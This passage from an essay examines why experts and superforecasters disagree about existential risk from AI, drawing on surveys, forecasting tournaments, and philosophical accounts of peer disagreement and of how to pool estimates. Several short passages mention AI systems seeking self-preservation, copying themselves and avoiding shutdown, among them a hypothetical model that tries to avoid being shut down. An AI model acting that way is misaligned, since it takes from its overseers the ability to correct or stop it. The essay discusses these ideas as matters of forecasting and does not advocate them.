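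Field tested shorter readings on 111 AI experts, mostly academics, who hadn't chosen to review anything. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, gave each of them one of four readings at random, and then asked again. Three of the readings warned about dangerous technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and one from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The experts became very slightly more concerned on average, but Field couldn't show that the readings had caused the change.

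He did find that an expert's opinions on different questions tended to go together. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risk. Another group saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected it to try to preserve itself. Even so, 77 percent of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

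Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments for AI risk. Of the experts he surveyed, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Among those who knew the research on supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

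This is weak evidence that ignorance causes scepticism. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of only 0.23 with rejecting the claim that people overstate the risk, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject, and about a tenth of the sample worked on AI safety for a living. A better test would be whether sceptics change their minds after studying the arguments at length.

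### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group, joined mixed teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally read another team's arguments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* reverses those numbers.

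In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that it used a form of reciprocal scoring, with bonuses for people who accurately predicted other participants' forecasts and also wrote persuasive explanations.

The median expert on AI gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6 percent for experts and 1 percent for superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people within a five-year period, they were 20 percent and 9 percent.

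The experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but in relative terms they were almost as far apart on nuclear war. The experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as high (0.55 percent versus 0.074 percent). People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. So part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile humanity is, or about how to estimate very small probabilities, and would remain even if everyone agreed about AI.

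Small probabilities are hard to measure. When the institute asked members of the public to give the probability of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of as a percentage, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That sounds right, but even a much smaller effect could account for an eightfold difference.

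The announcement also reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, consider this puzzling if participants were good Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if they mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, since they would not soon be proved wrong. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

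Bias could explain that pattern, but so could honest disagreement about what much more capable systems would do. Two people who expect the same progress over the next few years could make matching short-term forecasts and different long-term ones, even if neither has avoided the evidence.

In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format, describing slow exchanges of written notes with teammates they knew only by username. One said that feedback often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. If these were the main obstacles to agreement, smaller groups with more time and direct conversation should have moved much closer together.

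### Eight weeks of looking for the source of the disagreement

The institute tested this in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were experts who were very concerned about the risk, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

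They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million people or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. The definition did not include a future in which people lived comfortably under the permanent control of AI.

| Median estimate | Before | After |
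|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' before the discussion and still 167 times theirs afterwards. The discussion explains only part of this small change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

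Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so they weren't just misunderstanding one another. Eighty hours is also a lot of reading, so it's hard to attribute these sceptics' low estimates to not knowing the arguments. The result is weaker evidence of how far ordinary experts would move, because the institute chose people for how strongly they disagreed.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project were events that would happen or not happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. The most useful ones for settling a dispute are those to which the two sides give different probabilities. Suppose two people have these views:

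| | Chance of the event by 2030 | Risk by 2100 if it happens | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 60% | 30% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 4% | 0.25% | 1% |

They are now 24 percentage points apart. The gap will grow to 26 points if the event happens and shrink to 17.25 if it doesn't. If we take the chance of the event to be 40 percent, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap after 2030 is 20.75 points. If they had agreed on the chance of the event, the expected gap would have stayed at 24, because neither expects their own estimate to change on average.

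The real cruxes would narrow the disagreement less than this invented one. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, a group that tests AI systems and is now called METR, would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer should narrow a gap of 22.7 points to about 21.5. Another informative question for both groups was whether other people like them would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. This suggests that participants treated their peers' opinions as evidence, even though they hardly moved toward their opponents' views.

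Most of the disagreement was about what would happen later. The groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for even a very advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

More general differences lay behind these questions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents, and expected anything much more intelligent than humans to put humanity in similar danger. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, such as Carlsmith's. It is hard to name an event before 2030 that would settle which starting point is better.

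The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that AI would kill a large part of humanity, drive it extinct or leave people with very low wellbeing, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent. This question differed from the earlier one in both period and outcome, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the agreement. But the sceptics' answers show that they didn't think AI was harmless. One of them said that sceptics considered a 1 percent risk high, and another thought that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

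### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups' scores. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

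That overall tie hides a clear difference on AI. Both groups underestimated its progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
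| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four of these questions wrong, so they aren't independent tests of judgment. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where they again expected more change. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster thought $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected faster change in general, and AI happened to change quickly.

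The tournament has not yet shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. The institute had hoped to judge this by short-term accuracy, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. Questions on which those rules do well are a poor test of whether someone can foresee an unprecedented catastrophe. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

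By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI system would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. For the end of 2026, both groups' median forecast was that AI would reach the same success rate on tasks of about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

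The two groups had also moved closer on how much AI will matter. In 2025 and again in 2026, panel members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humanity scores 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved in nine months, during which AI systems improved a great deal and nobody paid the two groups to persuade each other. But people can expect AI to be enormously important and still think it very unlikely to cause extinction this century, as several of the sceptics in the 2023 project did.

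## Whether people who disagree about AI risk are peers, and what each account tells them

The two groups that spent eight weeks discussing AI risk in 2023 finished with median estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2100. If one participant holds the first estimate and another holds the second, how far each should move depends largely on whether they are peers. People on both sides of the wider debate often deny that the other side is well placed to judge.

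### Whether they have the same evidence

These two have discussed the subject for weeks and agree about more than their estimates suggest. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that both groups expected AI to outperform human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90 percent chance and the median concerned participant 88 percent. The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

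Experts who haven't taken part in such a project share less knowledge. In Field's survey, the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety, but the most concerned knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning. Each side can therefore argue, with some justification, that the other has gaps in its knowledge.

Employees of AI companies also have evidence that outsiders lack, because they can test models before release. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) suggests that someone with private evidence should estimate what other experts would think if they saw it, and allow for people's tendency to overrate their own discoveries. The natural test is to publish the evidence and see whether those experts change their minds, but an employee may not be free to publish it.

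Suppose the forecaster at 20 percent has watched an unreleased model try to avoid being shut down. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics in the 2023 project, but Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics would change their views if AI systems showed dangerous capabilities. The sceptic's 0.12 percent doesn't take her observation into account, so she should try to work out what he would say if he had seen it too, just as Elga's cloud-seeder asks what the weather forecaster would say if told about the seeding.

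Both estimates also date from spring 2023. Readers now have years of evidence that neither forecaster had then, and either forecaster might give a different number today.

### Whether they are equally good judges

Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned participants were all specialists. Estimating the risk takes some understanding of the technology, some sense of how governments and companies will react, and practice with small probabilities. A specialist and a superforecaster could be equally reliable overall while being better at different parts of the task, like Scott and Tim.

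The forecasting records of experts and superforecasters don't clearly favour either group. In the 2022 tournament, experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI, but the groups were almost equally accurate overall. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This is good evidence that both groups can forecast events a few years away, but it doesn't show whether either can forecast as far ahead as 2100.

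Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens won't help much, at least for a while. If we spread the 20 percent risk evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, it comes to about 2 percent by 2030. The sceptic's estimate for the same period is about 0.01 percent. Both would therefore expect no catastrophe by 2030, and seeing none would shift the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.02.

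*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It says that a doctor is obviously a better judge of an MRI scan than an eight-year-old, but that their opinions may deserve equal weight when predicting an apocalypse. That seems too strong, since a doctor could at least spot a bad argument about a pandemic. But if expertise tells us little about the distant future, 0.12 percent, or about one in 833, is hard to defend as a precise estimate. The sceptic can reply that ignorance is a reason to assign a low probability to any particular unprecedented event.

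Nobody has the data to show that the two people who disagree about AI risk are peers by Elga's definition. One may be the better judge, but neither has a good independent reason to claim to be, and for most practical purposes that is enough to make the disagreement worrying.

### Three winners of the same prize

Looking for the people with the best credentials doesn't settle the matter. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on deep neural networks. As Field notes, Hinton and Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger human civilisation, while LeCun thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero.

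All three clearly understand machine learning, but they disagree about what future systems will be like and whether people will be able to control them. Hinton points out that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. LeCun has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers will be able to build safe objectives into the systems that do.

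The two-to-one majority among the three men is weak evidence for a layperson to rely on, because the margin is only one vote and the men have known one another for decades. LeCun worked under Hinton in Toronto early in his career, and later worked with Bengio at Bell Labs. Agreement between any two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

The prize shows that all three are very good at making neural networks work, but not that they can predict how governments will regulate AI or what a much more capable system would want. They could be peers on machine learning even if none of them can reliably judge what will happen by 2100.

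### Who studies the arguments

People who worry about AI risk often say that their critics haven't engaged with the arguments. In the blog post *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell explains why this may mean less than it seems to. People who find an idea implausible tend to stop reading about it early, so most of those who study it at length will have found it plausible to begin with.

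Suppose 1,000 researchers hear that AI might cause human extinction. The idea seems plausible to 200 of them and silly to the other 800. Half of the first group study the arguments carefully, but only 5 percent of the second group do, which makes 100 believers and 40 sceptics. Even if nobody changes their mind, 71 percent of the people who have studied the arguments will think the risk is serious, compared with 20 percent of all the researchers.

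Lewis gives a real example of this pattern. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who spend the most time on arguments about God, are theists. He partly discounts their opinion because religious people are more likely to choose the subject. The same doubt applies to AI safety researchers. In Field's survey, they rated the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks at an average of 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Most of these safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme, and only 10 percent of the people Field emailed replied, so selection could have affected the result in several ways.

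The forecaster Nuño Sempere has raised a similar worry about the arguments themselves. People who believe the risk is high have spent years looking for reasons to believe it, some of them for a living. Far fewer people have worked as hard on the case against. A newcomer who reads everything available may therefore find the case for high risk more convincing than they would if both sides had worked equally hard.

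Selection doesn't show that the worried people are wrong, and it doesn't make a dismissive person's opinion better informed. We would learn more by seeing whether people change their minds when they study arguments they wouldn't otherwise have read. The sceptics in the 2023 project studied such arguments and hardly changed their minds, but any sceptics whom the arguments could easily persuade may have been persuaded long before the project began.

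It is also unclear which arguments a critic has to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is "no standard argument to respond to". Carlsmith's six-step argument is an obvious candidate, but a critic who found a flaw in it might be told that the best version of the argument is elsewhere.

### Who gains from the conclusion

Barnett and colleagues run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in people not seeing their work as dangerous. LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta. Critics of the other side point out that safety researchers' jobs, grants and reputations depend on others taking the risk seriously, and that a company may make its products sound more powerful by calling them dangerous. Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 project, had already spent a lot of money on reducing AI risk.

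Social pressure may matter as much as money. One commenter on *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, who had worked in a large technology company's AI lab, alleges that most people in machine learning base their moral decisions on what their colleagues reward and that good arguments have little effect. People in communities that worry about AI presumably also want to agree with their friends.

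Independence allows either forecaster to use a fact like this against the other, since the fact doesn't depend on any reasoning about AI risk. But Lewis thinks anyone who tries to discredit experts this way should be able to answer the question "How are you better?" A bias that affects both sides is a reason for both to be less sure, but not a reason for either to prefer their own view.

### What each account advises

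On the equal weight view, both forecasters should move a long way and end up with the same credence, unless one has independent grounds for thinking the other is a worse judge. There is slight evidence in each direction, but nowhere near enough to justify a refusal to move. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics spent more time on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which suggests they were more conscientious. Experts did better than superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, although the specialists in the two projects weren't all the same people.

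Each of them might try to avoid this advice as Ann did with Beth, by pointing to the many related questions on which they think the other is wrong. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, sceptics generally think the world is more resilient to catastrophes, and the groups also disagreed about how well humanity can coordinate to regulate AI. But these questions are part of the same dispute, so neither person can fairly use them to judge the other less reliable without separate evidence about who is right.

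On the right-reasons view, whoever judged the evidence correctly should keep their estimate, and the other person should adopt it. If the evidence supports 20 percent, the sceptic should multiply his estimate of 0.12 percent by more than 160. If it supports 0.12 percent, the concerned forecaster should lower her estimate from 20 percent to 0.12. If it supports 3 percent, both have misjudged it and should move to 3. They can't act on this advice because they can't agree on what the evidence supports.

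Kelly's total evidence view also makes the answer depend on what the evidence supports, but it gives the opinions some weight. If the evidence supports 0.12 percent, the sceptic should go up somewhat and the concerned forecaster should come down much further. If it supports 20 percent, she should come down a little and he should go up much further. How independently people reached their opinions also matters. The concerned participants came to the project largely through one funder and one social movement, so agreement among 11 of them counts for less than agreement among 11 strangers. Superforecasters who share habits, such as starting from how often things have happened before, aren't fully independent either.

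Permissivists can say that neither forecaster has made a mistake. If it is reasonable to start either from how slowly the world usually changes or from what humans did to other large mammals, both conclusions might be reasonable too. But the gap between the forecasters is a problem for this view. Her odds are 1 to 4 and his are about 1 to 832, so hers are 208 times as high, while the two engineers with standard priors and no floods on record differed by a factor of about 2. Someone could easily accept a difference as small as the engineers' and still think that at least one of the forecasters has made a mistake.

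A permissivist also needs to know which kind of disagreement produced the gap. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, divides the premises in debates about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. If two people define catastrophe differently, they haven't yet disagreed about its probability. If they differ only about how bad it would be, they should still agree on how likely it is. Permissivism helps only with factual and causal disagreements, such as whether a designer's intentions will reliably shape what a complex system does. Even in those cases, a forecaster who thinks the other's starting point is as good as her own has reason to give it some weight.

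### Why the pooling rule matters

If the forecasters accept that they should give each other equal weight, they still have to choose how to combine their estimates. The linear average of 20 percent and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, roughly six times the 1.7 percent given by the geometric mean of the odds. Either way, the sceptic has to raise his estimate of 0.12 percent at least 14-fold.

The rules also respond very differently when one of the numbers changes:

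| Opinions combined | Linear average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| One at 20%, one at 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| One at 20%, one at 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| One at 40%, one at 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| One at 20%, nine at 0.12% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Lowering the sceptic's estimate from 0.12 percent to 0.012 percent changes the geometric mean a great deal but hardly affects the linear average. That sensitivity is a serious drawback here, because people find it hard to tell tiny probabilities apart, and even superforecasters may not be able to distinguish these two.

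Linear averaging makes most sense if you think one of the two forecasters has the right picture of the world and you can't tell which. The risk is then equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.12 percent, which averages to about 10 percent. The geometric mean makes more sense if you think both are estimating the same quantity and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The two groups' disagreement seems to be more about whose picture is right, which favours the 10 percent figure. But that figure depends almost entirely on the concerned forecaster's weight. Giving her one tenth of the weight instead of half lowers it to 2.1 percent.

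Multiplying the odds, as the two doctors did when they agreed about a dose, would give 0.03 percent, lower than either estimate. Under that rule, 50 percent is neutral, so an estimate of 20 percent counts as evidence against a catastrophe. Nobody should start from an even chance that AI will destroy civilisation, so the rule needs a correction for the prior to suit this case.

### Whether to defer to experts at all

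Most people who wonder about AI risk are neither specialists nor superforecasters, and have to decide how much to trust those who are. Lewis argues for deferring almost completely. He thinks your own opinion should count for no more than that of one other equally able person, and for almost nothing compared with the opinions of experts. Once you know what the experts think, your own judgment adds no more than a sundial would if you had atomic clocks. When the experts disagree, he thinks you should have little confidence in any answer.

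Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks the danger from AI is extreme, attacks this attitude in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks you should ask what experts and institutions have an incentive to get right. The stock market is very hard to beat because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it. But no one could make money by correcting the Bank of Japan, whose policy Yudkowsky and some economists considered far too tight, and its officials did not suffer personally for being wrong. The bank later changed course, and he thinks the results vindicated the critics.

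He also reports successfully treating his partner's winter depression with far more light than standard light boxes provide, after he couldn't find a study that had tried it. In his view, an amateur can sometimes do better than the experts because nobody has had a good enough reason to investigate.

Lewis accepts that experts are sometimes badly wrong, but doubts that people can tell when. He thinks the outsiders who were proved right are outnumbered by those who have been rightly forgotten. He compares even the best contrarians to venture capitalists, who do better than chance but still lose most of their bets. Neither he nor Yudkowsky has properly counted the successes and failures, though such a count is what is most needed to resolve their dispute. One commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* attributes part of the dispute to Lewis worrying more about overconfidence and Yudkowsky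 worrying more about overcorrecting for it.

Yudkowsky's test gives little reason to expect the experts' consensus on AI risk to be accurate, because nobody gets prompt feedback on forecasts for 2100 and no market rewards people for getting them right. But a lone critic gets no more feedback than the experts do, so the test doesn't give anyone much reason to trust their own judgment instead.

Another problem with Lewis's advice is that someone has to choose the experts. He gives the example of a person in the early 1940s who wanted to know whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible. Explosives experts would probably have said no, and the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. For AI, the candidates are machine-learning researchers, safety researchers, forecasters and perhaps historians. The median AI researcher put extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5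 percent in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, while the median superforecaster in 2022 put extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The choice of experts still matters even allowing for the difference between the two questions.

As a compromise for hard cases like this, Lewis suggests using your own judgment to work out what a question depends on, then deferring to the relevant specialists on each part. Astronomers who dismissed space travel knew what acceleration it required, but rocket engineers were better judges of whether anyone could achieve it. Someone could do the same with Carlsmith's argument by asking computer scientists about the first step and economists about the incentives in the second. This still wouldn't satisfy the sceptics in the 2023 project, who distrusted arguments with many steps however good the estimate for each step was.

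### Reporting two numbers

Deferring to others also creates a problem for anyone who later combines the estimates. Suppose the concerned forecaster hears the sceptic's estimate, moves from 20 to 10 percent, and reports her estimate as 10 percent. A third person who averages her 10 percent with the sceptic's 0.12 percent gets about 5 percent. He has unknowingly given the sceptic's estimate three times as much weight as her original one, because her 10 percent already included the sceptic's figure.

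She can avoid this by giving two numbers. Her independent impression is the credence she reaches from her own reading of the evidence, without adjusting for what other people think. Her all-things-considered credence includes that adjustment. Lewis calls them "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered", and points out that the first is usually more useful to other people, although she believes the second. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* says he rarely sees anyone outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities make the distinction.

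In 2024 Hinton said that he personally thought the risk from AI was above 50 percent, but that he gave a figure of 10 to 20 percent after allowing for the opinions of other people he knew. Recording only the lower figure would hide how worried his own reading of the evidence makes him, even though that figure is the one he believes overall. When a survey asks for a single number, readers can't tell which kind of estimate a researcher has given.

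The two numbers also have different uses. A researcher can follow her independent impression when she decides what to work on, since a field learns more if its members don't all copy one another. Decisions that affect everyone should rest on the number that also takes other people's views into account. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who has his own views on monetary policy but says that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy.

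Even two numbers don't show how much evidence supports them. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a risk occurring. One adviser might estimate 10 percent from detailed evidence on both sides, while another with no evidence of his own might reach the same figure by averaging 20 percent and 0.12 percent. A single new safety test should probably change the second adviser's estimate much more than the first's.
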